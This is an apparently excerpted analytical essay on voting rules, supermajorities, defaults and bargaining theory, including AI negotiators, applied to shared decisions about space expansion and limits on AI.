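Even if the parties agree on who may vote, they still need a decision rule, which turns the votes into a single outcome. Different rules can produce very different outcomes from the same votes. Suppose the voters form five equal blocs that disagree about when expansion into space should begin. One bloc wants to leave now, and the others want to wait 50, 100, 500 and 10,000 years. The first probe would leave at these times under six rules:

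| Rule | How it works | Departure |
|---|---|---|
| Free action | Any bloc may launch when it likes | Now |
| Majority | Three of the five blocs must be ready to go | Year 100 |
| Four-fifths | Four of the five must be ready | Year 500 |
| Unanimity | All five must be ready | Year 10,000 |
| Averaging | The blocs take the mean of their five dates | Year 2,130 |
| Random ballot | The blocs draw one ballot and follow it | Any of the five dates, each with a 20% chance |

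Many elections use plurality rule, in which the option with the most first choices wins. Here it produces a five-way tie. If the impatient bloc had 21% of the voters and the others slightly less than 20% each, the probes would leave at once, even though 79% of the voters wanted to wait.

In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill argues that plurality rule collects almost no information from voters and represents their wishes very poorly. Researchers have known of better methods for decades, but hardly any major institution has adopted them, because a new rule would change who holds power. The first rule the parties adopt may therefore last a long time.

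### The default under unanimity

Under unanimity, a single objection leaves the default in place. The table gives year 10,000 for a default under which nobody may launch until all the blocs agree to it. If instead anybody may launch until all the blocs agree on a ban, the impatient bloc refuses to agree and the first probe leaves today. With the same voters and the same rule, changing the default makes the departure 10,000 years earlier.

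The default also matters under a four-fifths rule. If a ban needs the support of four of the five blocs to stay in force, it ends in year 50, when the second bloc withdraws its support.

| Blocs that must agree | Departure if the default is a ban | Departure if the default is free action |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | Year 100 | Year 100 |
| 4 of 5 | Year 500 | Year 50 |
| 5 of 5 | Year 10,000 | Now |

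Only majority rule gives the same date in both columns. Osborne calls a rule neutral if it gives no option, including the status quo, any special weight. Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that is neutral, treats all voters alike, and makes a winning or tied option win outright if some voter moves toward it. A supermajority rule is not neutral, so anyone who proposes one should be able to explain why a mistake in one direction is worse than in the other.

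### Why a date is an easy case

The five blocs disagree along a single line, from earlier to later dates. Each has a favorite date and likes other dates less the further they are from it on either side. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. According to Duncan Black's median voter theorem, if an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences along the same line, the median of their favorites beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote.

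The median here is year 100. The three blocs that want to leave by then vote for it over any later date, and the three that want to wait at least that long vote for it over any earlier one.

No bloc can gain by lying about its favorite date, because a lie either leaves the median unchanged or moves it further from that date. If the most patient bloc asks for a million years, the median is still 100. If it pretends to want year 20, the median falls to 50, which it likes even less.

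Under supermajority rules, too, voters can't gain by lying. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) explains that this is true of any rule that picks the earliest favorite, or the one at any other fixed place in the order. The economist Hervé Moulin described the whole family of such rules in 1980, in a theorem restated in *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (2026). Suppose a rule treats all n voters alike, never picks an outcome when another would be better for some and worse for none, and never lets a voter gain by lying. Then it must work by adding n − 1 fixed votes to the n real ones and taking the median.

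With five blocs, there are four fixed votes. If two are for leaving now and two for the distant future, the result is ordinary majority rule. Moving a third vote to the distant future gives the four-fifths rule, which selects year 500, and moving all four gives unanimity, which selects year 10,000. The fixed votes make the rule favor waiting, and the blocs have to agree on how strongly it should do so.

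The theorem doesn't cover every dispute about a date. A bloc might want to leave at once to get ahead of a rival but, if it can't, prefer to wait as long as possible, which gives its preferences two peaks. The median also doesn't reflect how strongly each bloc feels. Three blocs that would find a longer wait mildly annoying can outvote two that expect an early launch to end in disaster.

### Averages and lotteries

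Averaging seems to give more weight to strong feelings, because a more extreme vote moves the result further. But voters can exaggerate. The bloc that wants to wait 10,000 years can get exactly that by asking for 49,350 years, since

(0 + 50 + 100 + 500 + 49,350) / 5 = 10,000.

The other blocs can't cancel this out, because they can't ask for less than zero. If they all ask for zero, the patient bloc asks for 50,000.

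The blocs could set a maximum request. If it is 10,000 years, the four blocs that find the average too late all ask for zero, the patient bloc asks for 10,000, and the average is 2,000. If it is 20,000 years, the average is 4,000. The date then depends mostly on the maximum, which the blocs would have to choose by some other rule.

Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, found that when people vote strategically under an averaging rule, the result is the median of their true wishes and a set of fixed numbers that depend on their voting weights. With a maximum of 10,000 years, the fixed numbers are 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000, and the median of these and the five true wishes is 2,000. The patient minority does much better than it would under majority rule, which is the kind of protection Renault and Trannoy had in mind. They also calculate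 that, with many voters whose true average lies in the middle of the permitted range, strategic voting moves the result by at most roughly a fifth of the range.

The statistician Francis Galton preferred the median. In a remark quoted in *Statistical Investigations*, he objected that an average gives "cranks" voting power in proportion to their crankiness. This is a good reason to avoid averaging when voters have a lot to gain from exaggeration. But the median is less fair to a minority with a good reason for an extreme view, such as evidence that any launch in the next thousand years would be a disaster.

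A random ballot gives nobody a reason to lie, because a voter's ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then that voter's first choice wins. According to *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015), the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that when voters rank the options without ties, every efficient rule that uses chance and never rewards lying is a random dictatorship, in which each voter has a fixed chance of deciding the outcome. The random ballot is the random dictatorship that gives every voter the same chance.

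But a random ballot can override near-total agreement. If 99 parties want to wait and one wants to launch, there is a 1% chance of a launch. If they draw again every year, the chance of a launch within a century is 63%. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (2025) shows that tolerating a little dishonesty makes efficient rules only slightly more decisive if voters may be nearly indifferent between their two favorite options.

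A random ballot also misses compromises. Suppose five parties have different favorites, each worthless to the other four, but all would be 90% as happy with a compromise as with their own favorite. The random ballot gives each party 20% of what it wants on average, while the compromise would give each of them 90%.

### How large should the majority be?

In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2015), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out how large a majority to require when any single party can decide the outcome for everybody. He studied a form of geoengineering in which aircraft would release reflective particles high in the atmosphere to cool the planet. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled it in a similar way, by about half a degree Celsius for a year or two. Using aircraft might cost around $8 billion a year, so one medium-sized country could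 set the temperature for the whole world.

Climate change usually involves free riding, because each country would like the others to pay for cutting emissions. Geoengineering has what Weitzman calls a free-driver problem. It is so cheap that, without rules, the country that wants the most cooling decides how much every country gets, just as the most impatient bloc decides when the first probe leaves.

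In his model, y is the actual amount of geoengineering, and each voter has a preferred amount. A voter who gets too much loses λ for every unit of excess, and one who gets too little loses 1 − λ for every missing unit. Let F be the fraction of voters who already have at least as much as they want. Raising y slightly hurts them and helps everyone else, so for each unit of increase the average loss changes by

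λF − (1 − λ)(1 − F) = F − (1 − λ).

This is negative as long as F is below 1 − λ, which means that more than a fraction λ of the voters still want more. An increase is therefore worthwhile if at least that fraction votes for it. The required majority is

λ = cost of too much / (cost of too much + cost of too little).

If doing too much and doing too little are equally bad, λ is one half and the rule is ordinary majority rule. If doing too much is three times as bad, an increase needs three-quarters of the votes and a decrease needs only a quarter. Weitzman proposed three-quarters for geoengineering but admitted the number was somewhat arbitrary. A more cautious person might prefer four-fifths, and a less cautious one two-thirds.

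For a launch, "too much" means too early. Suppose each year too late costs a bloc one unit and each year too early costs it three. The five blocs' losses then add up as follows:

| Departure | Total loss |
|---|---|
| Now | 31,950 |
| Year 50 | 31,400 |
| Year 100 | 31,050 |
| Year 500 | 29,850 |
| Year 10,000 | 39,350 |

Year 500 is the best date, and a three-quarters rule would choose it, because three-quarters of five blocs rounds up to four. It remains the best date as long as leaving a year too early is between 1.5 and 4 times as bad as leaving a year too late. If leaving early is more than 4 times as bad, the blocs should wait for the most patient one. By the same reasoning, unanimity among 100 equal parties makes sense only if leaving a year too early is more than 99 times as bad.

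For space expansion, the ratio could be that large, since even a small reduction in risk would outweigh the galaxies lost by waiting. But someone who thinks that delay raises the risk would calculate an enormous ratio in the opposite direction. Weitzman's rule needs one ratio for everybody. Ideally, he would have the parties agree on it at a constitutional convention before they know how it will affect them, but this is hard to arrange when some of them already plan to leave.

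In one way, the rule suits a ceiling on AI better than it suits a probe launch, because the parties can lower the ceiling as well as raise it. Reversing a decision to launch is much less useful once the probe has left. Three-quarters of the votes could raise the ceiling, and a quarter could lower it if the danger looked worse than expected.

But the harm from moving too fast or too slowly varies more from person to person, as with the 25-year-old and the 78-year-old who disagreed about when to launch superintelligence. Launching at the older person's date lowers the younger one's chance of seeing a successful launch by about 1.5 percentage points for each year too early. Waiting until year 38 lowers it by about 0.7 points for each year too late. That ratio of a little over 2 to 1 would justify requiring a majority of about 70%. The 78-year-old wants to launch within months, so almost any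 mistake in timing would be a delay for that person.

Weitzman acknowledged that his result depends on strong assumptions. Everyone must have the same ratio, and losses must grow in proportion to the size of the mistake, which would not be true of a launch that might kill everybody. He also had no good answer to why a country would accept a binding vote.

He did see one advantage over agreements to cut emissions: holding back from geoengineering requires no expensive effort, so nobody has to argue about how to divide the expense before voting. The same is true of not launching probes. It is less true of a limit on AI, because a very large part of the burden falls on people who die waiting for a cure.

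### When the options differ in kind

A date is a position on a line, but many plans for space are not. Suppose three equal blocs are choosing between no expansion (N), robots only (R) and full settlement (F):

| Bloc | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservationists | N | R | F |
| Scientists | R | F | N |
| Settlers | F | N | R |

All three rankings make sense. The conservationists want as little interference as possible. The scientists care most about exploration, which robots can do at the least risk. The settlers want people to live among the stars, but if people can't go, they would rather leave the stars alone than hand them over to robots.

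In majority votes between two options, N beats R, R beats F, and F beats N, each by two blocs to one. Whichever option is chosen, two of the three blocs would prefer another. This is a voting cycle, often named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who studied such votes in the eighteenth century.

Black's theorem doesn't apply here because it requires single-peaked preferences. Preferences are single-peaked only if the three options can be placed on a line so that no bloc ranks the middle one last, but each option is some bloc's last choice.

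A cycle gives power to whoever arranges the votes. Suppose the blocs first vote on two options, then match the winner against the third, and always vote honestly:

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| N or R | N | N or F | F |
| R or F | R | R or N | N |
| F or N | F | F or R | R |

The option that enters last always wins, so a chair who knows the rankings can get any result.

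Voting in stages doesn't solve this. Suppose the blocs first decide whether to expand at all and then decide how. The settlers foresee that robots would win the second vote, and they prefer no expansion to that, so they join the conservationists in voting against expansion. The civilization stays home, although two of the three blocs would have preferred full settlement.

Cycles may not be common. Osborne reports that with three options, at least 91% of all possible combinations of rankings have an option that no other can beat. With eight options, the figure can be as low as about 58%. This suggests that a long list of plans is more likely to produce a cycle than a short one, though the figures are not forecasts, because real opinions tend to follow patterns.

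Combining two simple questions can also leave a vote without a stable winner. Suppose the parties vote on packages of a departure date and a speed limit. If each party judges a package by adding its distances from the party's preferred date and preferred speed limit, the package with the median date and the median speed limit can't lose to any other. If they judge by straight-line distance instead, every package generally loses to some other package. The parties may therefore do better to vote on the date and the speed limit separately, as long as their wishes about one don't depend much on the other.

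### What Arrow, Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of ranking options can avoid such problems in every case. His theorem covers methods that take the voters' rankings, without ties, and produce a single consistent ranking for society. There must be finitely many voters and at least three options, and the method must work for every possible combination of rankings. The theorem places two conditions on it:

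- If every voter ranks x above y, society ranks x above y.
- Society's ranking of x and y depends only on how each voter ranks those two options.

Arrow proved that the only methods satisfying both conditions are dictatorships, in which society's ranking always matches that of one particular voter.

Majority votes between pairs satisfy both conditions, but when there is a cycle they don't produce a consistent ranking. A points system always produces one but violates the second condition. Suppose five new blocs each give two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third. Three blocs rank the options N, R, F, and the other two rank them R, N, F.

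| | N | R | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five vote honestly | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| The two R supporters put F above N | 6 | 7 | 2 |

In both cases, three blocs rank N above R and two rank R above N. Yet R overtakes N because two blocs changed where they rank F, an option with no chance of winning.

The same example shows how lying can pay. The two R supporters don't really prefer F to N, but by pretending to, they get their first choice. Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved that almost every rule has this weakness. Suppose there are finitely many voters and at least three options, voters may submit any ranking without ties, and the rule always picks exactly one option. Suppose also that:

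- If every voter has the same first choice, the rule picks it.
- No voter can ever get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking.

Then the rule is a dictatorship, which always picks one particular voter's first choice.

The theorems show that no method is perfect for every occasion, but some methods are still better than others. With only two options, majority rule satisfies all the conditions, though it needs a way to break ties. The theorems also don't apply if the voters' preferences are known to be single-peaked, because the rule then doesn't have to handle every possible ranking. An odd number of blocs choosing a date can therefore avoid both results, but the theorems still apply to the blocs choosing between robots and settlers.

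Arrow's theorem covers only methods that use rankings, so it doesn't apply to a method that also compares how much each person gains or loses. Such a method needs a believable measure of those gains and losses, which is difficult to get when everyone has a reason to overstate them. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem covers only rules that leave nothing to chance, so a random ballot can remove the incentive to lie without making anyone a dictator.

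Their theorem also doesn't show how often voters would gain by lying. To gain, they usually need a good idea of how others will vote, and a misjudged lie can leave them with a worse result. But making the procedure more complicated doesn't avoid the theorem. Osborne explains that if each voter has a best move whatever the others do, we could replace the procedure with a simpler one in which voters report their true rankings and get the same result. The theorem would then apply to the simpler procedure.

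### Sharing influence over many issues

A minority that loses one vote may be able to win another. *Fair Public Decision Making* (Conitzer, Freeman and Shah, 2016) opens with a couple choosing a restaurant. Alice wants Italian food and Bob wants Indian, so one of them will be disappointed. If they are also going to see a film, Bob can agree to Italian food in return for choosing the film, so that each of them decides one part of the evening they share.

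In the formal version, n parties decide m issues at once. Each party assigns a value to every option, and its total is the sum of its values for the winning options. Its proportional share is 1/n of the total it would get if it decided every issue alone.

Suppose the settlers and the conservationists disagree on four issues. Each side gets the value shown if it wins an issue and nothing if it loses:

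| Issue | Value to settlers | Value to conservationists |
|---|---|---|
| Departure date | 40 | 20 |
| Size of nature reserves | 10 | 40 |
| Messages to aliens | 20 | 30 |
| Ceiling on AI | 30 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Each side's proportional share is 50. If the settlers have 51% of the votes and a majority vote decides every issue, they get 100 and the conservationists get nothing. If the settlers instead decide the departure date and the ceiling on AI, while the conservationists decide the other two issues, each side gets 70.

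Conitzer and colleagues compare several methods for finding such outcomes. In the simplest, the parties take turns, each settling one issue of its choice. This can miss good compromises. Suppose that on each of two issues, each side's favorite option is worth 1 to that side and nothing to the other, while a compromise is worth 2/3 to both. Taking turns gives each side 1, but compromising on both issues would give each side 4/3.

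Another method, borrowed from bargaining theory, is to choose the outcome that maximizes the product of the parties' total values. In the four-issue example, each side gets 70, for a product of 4,900. If any party gets nothing, the product is zero, so this method ensures that every party gets something whenever possible.

No method can guarantee everyone a proportional share, because with a single yes-or-no issue somebody has to lose. Conitzer and colleagues therefore use a weaker guarantee, that each party would reach its share if it could change the result on one issue. They prove that the product method always meets this guarantee and always chooses an outcome that can't be made better for one party without making it worse for another.

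This guarantee gives little protection if one issue outweighs all the rest. Suppose both sides value the departure date at 97 and each of the other three issues at 1. If the settlers win everything, the conservationists get nothing. Yet the guarantee holds, because changing the departure date alone in the conservationists' favor would give them 97, far above their share of 50. The product method does slightly better by giving the side that loses on the departure date the other three issues, worth 3 in total.

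*Fairness Concepts for Indivisible Items with Externalities* (2021) proposes a stronger guarantee, called general fair share. But no guarantee can make winning three minor issues compensate for losing the one that matters. A coin flip would give each side 50 on average, but the loser would still have almost nothing, and no one could undo an early launch.

A compromise on the main issue would help much more. If a date in the middle were worth 60 to each side, both would get more than their share whatever was decided on the other three issues. This could work if the sides disagree about when to go, but it is unlikely to help if one side believes nobody should ever leave.

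The method also treats the issues as independent, although an early launch might make the size of nature reserves much more important. *Proportionality for Constrained Public Decisions* (2024) studies cases where the answer to one question limits the answers to others, and finds that only some fairness guarantees still hold. Conitzer and colleagues also assume that everyone's values are known. If parties report their own values, one could gain influence over the issues it cares about by exaggerating how much they matter to it.

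### Which rule for which choice

The parties don't have to use one rule for everything. A reasonable assignment would be:

| Kind of choice | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| A position on a line, with similar costs on both sides | How often to review a treaty | Majority |
| A position on a line, with higher costs on one side | A ceiling on AI | Supermajority to move in the dangerous direction, minority to move back |
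| An irreversible yes-or-no decision | Launching the first probe or answering an alien signal | Supermajority to act, with a ban as the default |
| Several different plans | No expansion, robots only or full settlement | Majority votes between every pair, with a fallback in case of a cycle |
| Many issues of similar importance | Reserves, speed limits and shared research | Proportional influence |
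| A choice between equally good options | Which of two suitable sites to launch from | Random ballot |

The table omits unanimity because one party could then keep a bad default in place forever. Unanimity can still work for a small group, or for giving up a protection that belongs to each member individually. The table also omits averaging, because it rewards exaggeration, and free action, because it leaves the decision to whoever is most eager.

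If several plans form a cycle, a sensible fallback is the one that keeps the others possible. In the example that means no expansion for now, since the parties can launch robots or settlers later but can't call them back. The conservationists will like this fallback more than the settlers will, and may misstate their preferences to create a cycle. An expiry date on the fallback would reduce the temptation, because they would gain only a delay.

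The majority required for an irreversible act should depend on how much harm acting too early would do compared with acting too late. For a launch, two-thirds seems too low if the danger is extinction, but a requirement close to unanimity would let a tiny group block every launch. The parties will find it easier to agree on a majority before they know who is ready to launch. MacAskill suggests using realistic simulations to compare decision procedures before choosing one, so the parties could test each proposed majority on thousands of simulated disputes, including some that they would lose.

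## Whether AI negotiators could settle it

Most voting rules leave somebody outvoted. A defender of dividing everything up can reply that the parties won't need to vote, because capable AI will make bargaining almost effortless. If B and C don't want A to launch a probe, their AIs can pay A's AI to wait. On this view, owners can reach any shared choice by trading, and only the effort of negotiating has ever stopped them.

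### Coase's claim

*The Problem of Social Cost*, by the economist Ronald Coase (1960), describes a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land. A third steer would destroy $3 of crops. If the rancher must pay for damage, keeping that steer costs him $3. If he doesn't have to, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of it, so keeping it still costs him $3 in lost income. As long as bargaining is free, he keeps the same number of cattle either way.

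The same reasoning applies to the earlier gamble, in which A, B and C hold 100 units each. Launching raises A's expected holdings to 103.5 units and cuts B's and C's to 90 each. If A is free to launch, B and C can each pay it 3 units to wait, which leaves A with 106 and each of them with 97. If B and C can forbid the launch, A would have to offer each of them at least 10 units for permission, but it expects to gain only 3.5 from launching. Nobody launches in either case, but A ends up 6 units richer if it starts with the right to launch.

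Coase pointed out that people can't trade rights until somebody has defined them, and whether anyone starts with a right to launch superintelligence is itself a shared choice. The starting rights can also change the outcome. Medema (2020) states the theorem this way: free bargaining among rational people leads to an efficient result under any starting rights, but to the same result only if wealth doesn't affect what people would pay or accept. A 78-year-old with modest savings might want an early launch. If others have the right to block it, the 78-year-old can offer them no more than those savings. If the 78-year-old has the right to an early launch, no sum may be enough to buy it, because someone who dies before a later launch can't use the money.

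Seb Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, makes the most ambitious case for AI bargaining. He works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. In one of his examples, an AI acting for a family whose child has asthma charges diesel trucks a fee for using the street. A truck's AI then pays the fee or reroutes the truck. If a factory wants to pollute more, the AIs of 10,000 residents can immediately form a coalition and name a single price.

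But Krier doesn't think bargaining can settle everything. He says the starting rights should be chosen collectively, through democratic politics. He also says that nobody can put a price on a technology that lets one actor threaten civilization, so the state has to forbid it. By that standard, neither A's gamble with everyone's existence nor the most dangerous AI research is open to bargaining. Bargaining might still settle how much the parties waste on racing, how large the nature reserves should be, or when to leave once the risks are small.

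### What AI removes and what it doesn't

Coase listed the costs of making a deal: finding out whom to deal with, telling them the terms, negotiating, drawing up a contract and checking that everyone keeps it. Obadia (2026), in a plan for a British research program, writes that AI is collapsing these costs. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, also expect them to fall, but warn that AI agents could clog markets and obscure prices. They leave open whether people will be better off overall.

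Even free negotiation doesn't remove the temptation to stay out of an agreement. Suppose B and C sign a pact not to launch that binds only those who sign. By staying out and launching alone, A gets 103.5 units instead of 100. B and C are in the same position, so each would like to be the one outsider. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) finds a similar problem among firms that replace workers with AI. Each firm saves on wages, but the workers it lays off buy less from the other firms. Firms would keep automating even if they could negotiate for free, because each one gains by automating regardless of what the others do.

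The parties could agree that the pact takes effect only if everybody signs. A party that stays out can then no longer rely on the others' restraint. If the alternative is that all three launch and expect about 84 units each, all three should sign. This works well when the parties know what the others want. But it also gives every party a veto, and a party with a veto has a reason to hide what it would accept. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) gives the example of someone who would happily trade ten oranges for one apple but may pretend to care less about apples, in the hope of trading only five.

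### Many vetoes and hidden values

Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied a yes-or-no decision that requires everyone's agreement. Each party privately knows how much it would gain or lose from a yes, and the parties' values are independent of one another. The paper proves that, under mild further conditions, the chance that the parties reach a worthwhile yes falls towards zero as their number grows. This can happen even when everyone knows that a yes would be worthwhile overall.

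Suppose n parties are considering a joint launch. Each would either gain or lose 1 unit, with equal probability, and only that party knows which. The launch is worthwhile if more parties gain than lose. Since any party can veto it, the gainers have to pay each loser at least 1 unit.

But a gainer can claim to be a loser. If the launch goes ahead anyway, the liar gains 1 from it and collects another 1 in compensation. To keep gainers honest, the deal must leave them about as well off as if they had lied. With thousands of parties, one party's answer almost never decides whether the launch happens, so lying carries little risk. Everyone would then have to receive about 1 unit in payment, with nobody to pay it. With only three parties, a lie often stops the launch, which gives gainers a reason to be honest.

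The last column below shows the best result any voluntary procedure can achieve if payments must balance on average, however clever the negotiators are.

| Parties | Chance that the launch is worthwhile | Highest possible chance of agreeing to it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 50% | 29% |
| 11 | 50% | 12% |
| 21 | 50% | 2% |
| 101 | 50% | About 1 in 3 million |

In this example, the default is that nobody launches. If the default were instead that anyone may launch until everyone agrees on a ban, the same problem would prevent the ban. So a large group with vetoes and hidden values will usually be stuck with the default it started with, even if negotiating takes no time or effort.

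*Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (Kambhampati, 2026) describes a related case that the economist Rafael Rob studied in 1989. A company wants to build a polluting plant, every resident can veto it, and only the residents know how much the pollution would hurt them. As the number of residents grows, the chance that the company can build falls towards zero. Kambhampati reaches a similar result for a firm that provides a public good and guards against the worst case instead of relying on known probabilities. When there are many people, the firm almost never provides the good unless nearly everyone values it highly.

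These results depend on the total cost rising with the number of people. In *Public-Good Provision with Many Participants*, Hellwig (2003) studied public goods whose cost doesn't depend on how many people use them. If there is a limit to how much of the good is worth having, a large group provides close to the ideal amount. *Strength in Numbers* (2021) shows that voluntary agreement eventually fails if the cost grows faster than the square root of the number of people, for example if a hundred times as many people make a project more than ten times as expensive.

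The three choices in dispute include some projects that voluntary agreement could probably settle and some that it probably could not. A study of whether vacuum decay is possible has the same total cost whether ten parties share it or ten billion, so they could probably agree to pay for it. A launch that endangers everybody does more total harm the more parties there are, so a deal to compensate them all would probably fail.

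Krier suggests several ways to deal with people who hold out for more money. In one, homeowners facing a developer form a bargaining club. Each privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, software combines these into one offer, and everyone receives the same price. He argues that members have little reason to exaggerate, because doing so could make the deal fail and wouldn't raise their own payment. But if the price is 10 and one member really needs 50, the deal fails unless the club can outvote that member. Krier also suggests charging people who keep naming extreme prices, or making a coalition that blocks a project pay for what others lose. These charges might work well, but somebody needs the authority to impose them, and if the parties must agree unanimously to grant it, any of them can hold out again.

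Reducing the number of negotiators helps too. Five delegates, each representing two billion people, would negotiate far better than ten billion people with a veto each. But each group would first have to decide what to tell its delegate, which would again require voting.

The parties could also drop the veto and let a majority approve a deal, though the default would still influence the result. In *Mechanism Design by a Politician*, Valvassori Bolgè (2024) studied a proposer who needs only a majority to approve a public good and a way of paying for it. Raising the default, which is what people would get if the proposal failed, could lead the proposer to provide more of the good or less of it.

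### Buying agreement before a vote

Bargaining looks much better when everyone's values are known. *Stabilizing Welfare-Maximizing Decisions via Endogenous Transfers* (Kavner, 2026) describes a vote before which parties can promise one another payments that depend on which option wins. In the paper's example, five parties can adopt a plan only if all of them rank it first, and otherwise they get the default.

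| | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 | Party 4 | Party 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the default | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 13 |
| Value of the plan | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 11 | 17 |
| Payment if the plan wins | +2 | 0 | +1 | +1 | −4 | 0 |
| Value of the plan after payments | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 17 |

Without payments, only Party 5 prefers the plan. With payments, Party 5 still gains 4 units and nobody else loses. Ties go to the plan. Kavner proves that when everyone must agree, some set of payments always leads to the option with the highest total value, and no group can do better by changing its votes or promises.

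Lazrak and Zhang (2025), in *Unlocking Democratic Efficiency*, prove a similar result for majority and supermajority votes on a reform that does more good than harm. The strongest supporters sometimes have to pay lukewarm ones even when the reform already has a majority, because opponents could otherwise buy the lukewarm votes. The result also depends on a norm that nobody withdraws a promise unless its recipient agrees. Without that norm, there may be no stable outcome.

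Both models assume that promises are enforceable and that the parties' values are known. In Kavner's example, Party 5 gains 8 units from the plan before payments and gives up 4 of them. If the other four overstated their losses by more than 4 units in total, Party 5 would refuse to pay and the plan would fail. AI could probably help enforce promises, but it is less clear whether it could reveal what the parties really want.

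### Could a delegate prove what its party wants?

A party could let others examine the code and instructions of the AI system that bargains on its behalf, which it can't do with a human negotiator's mind. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) summarizes research on programs that read one another's code. Two such programs can cooperate even in a game played only once, if each is written to cooperate once it proves that the other will. But full transparency can produce strange or unstable results.

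Secure hardware could allow a party to reveal a secret without losing control of it. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) considers an inventor who wants to sell an idea. Once the inventor explains it, the buyer can use it without paying, so the inventor keeps it secret and there is no deal. If both sides send AI agents into a sealed computing environment, the agents can examine the idea and negotiate a price, and only their final decision comes out. Parties to a shared choice could reveal their true limits in the same way.

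Others can verify what a party told its delegate, but not whether that was true. In the launch example, a party that would gain 1 unit can tell its delegate that it would lose 1. The delegate can then honestly prove that it is following its instructions. To detect the lie, inspectors would have to examine the party's past choices, its private messages or perhaps its brain.

AI may be good at working out what people want. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had an AI shop for a consumer it knew only from a written description. The seller's side could infer from the conversation alone what the consumer was willing to pay, almost dollar for dollar. Disobedience by the shopping AI didn't cause the leak, so instructing it to keep secrets wouldn't solve the problem.

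If AI could estimate everyone's values this well, Mailath and Postlewaite's result would matter much less, because people who stood to gain could no longer pretend they would lose. But people would lose a lot of privacy and could face higher prices. Someone who badly wants to save a particular galaxy might have to pay nearly everything it is worth to them. Parties would also learn to behave so that the AI underestimated how much they would pay.

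Hidden actions are another problem. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) shows that the best outcome may be unreachable when people can act in secret, even if all their private information is known. For example, a party could accept payment for waiting while secretly building probes. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026) concludes that verifiable evidence can distinguish real restraint from empty promises, but only within a clearly defined boundary. A delegate might prove that it has never ordered a launch without proving that its party has no other delegate.

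### How the default shapes the deal

Even parties with nothing to hide have to divide what they gain from agreeing. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over the default. If a deal gives them u₁ and u₂, and the default would give them d₁ and d₂, they should maximize

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂).

Nash proved that his bargaining solution is the only one that is efficient, treats identical parties alike, does not depend on the units each side uses to measure its gains, and stays the same when options that neither side would have chosen are removed.

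Suppose settlers and conservationists can create 100 units of value by agreeing on a plan for space, and can divide those units as they like. Under a ban on launches, failure to agree would leave the settlers with 10 units and the conservationists with 40. If the settlers get x, the product is (x − 10)(60 − x), which is largest when x is 35. With free launches as the default, the figures are reversed:

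| Default | Settlers without a deal | Conservationists without a deal | Settlers with a deal | Conservationists with a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on launches | 10 | 40 | 35 | 65 |
| Free launches | 40 | 10 | 65 | 35 |

The default moves 30 units from one side to the other, even though both sides sign a deal and the default never takes effect. Better negotiators can help the parties find the 100 units, but they don't make the default fair. The parties would therefore fight over the default before bargaining began, and they couldn't settle that fight by bargaining without another default.

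The timing of the bargain also matters. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* that many people today would be satisfied with a fairly modest amount of wealth, so a deal made now could give them most of what they want while taking little from others. Once they are extremely rich, their remaining wishes may be ones that every extra galaxy helps satisfy equally, such as owning more galaxies than anyone else, so a later deal might have to give them far more.

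A party may also be able to impose an outcome instead of bargaining. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power* (Powell, 1996) models negotiators who can do this, and only they know how much they would lose in the process. In space expansion, the party closest to launching probes has this power. If the others misjudge how much it would lose by launching, they may offer too little, and it may launch instead of agreeing.

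### Moral trade and extortion

MacAskill and Moorhouse are hopeful about moral trade, in which people with different values each give up something they care less about. If Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about litter, Bob can start recycling in return for Annie not littering, and both will think the world has improved. In the far future, a minority that cares about the welfare of digital minds could pay everyone else to treat them well. If good treatment costs little, even a small group could afford it.

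Some groups could also share resources. People who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom could build a society of blissful, wise beings. Both groups might prefer this to dividing the resources in half. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to help by finding such deals and making contracts that nobody can break.

Similar values don't always make trade easier. Two groups who both want to fill the universe with worship, but of different gods, have little to offer each other. More generally, if both sides want as many resources as possible and each has a very particular use for them, a compromise may be hardly better than each side using its own share separately. MacAskill and Moorhouse think moral trade will help much less in these cases.

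Extortion is a bigger danger. Suppose Alice doesn't care about animals and Bob does. Alice can threaten to mistreat a large number of them unless Bob hands over some of his resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably wish Alice had never been involved.

A threat works in Nash's model by making the default worse for the other side. If launches are free, the settlers would get 40 units without a deal and the conservationists 10. Suppose the settlers can commit to wrecking places the conservationists love if talks fail, which would leave the settlers with 20 units and the conservationists with −30. The best deal under Nash's rule now gives the settlers 75 units instead of 65, even though they never carry out the threat.

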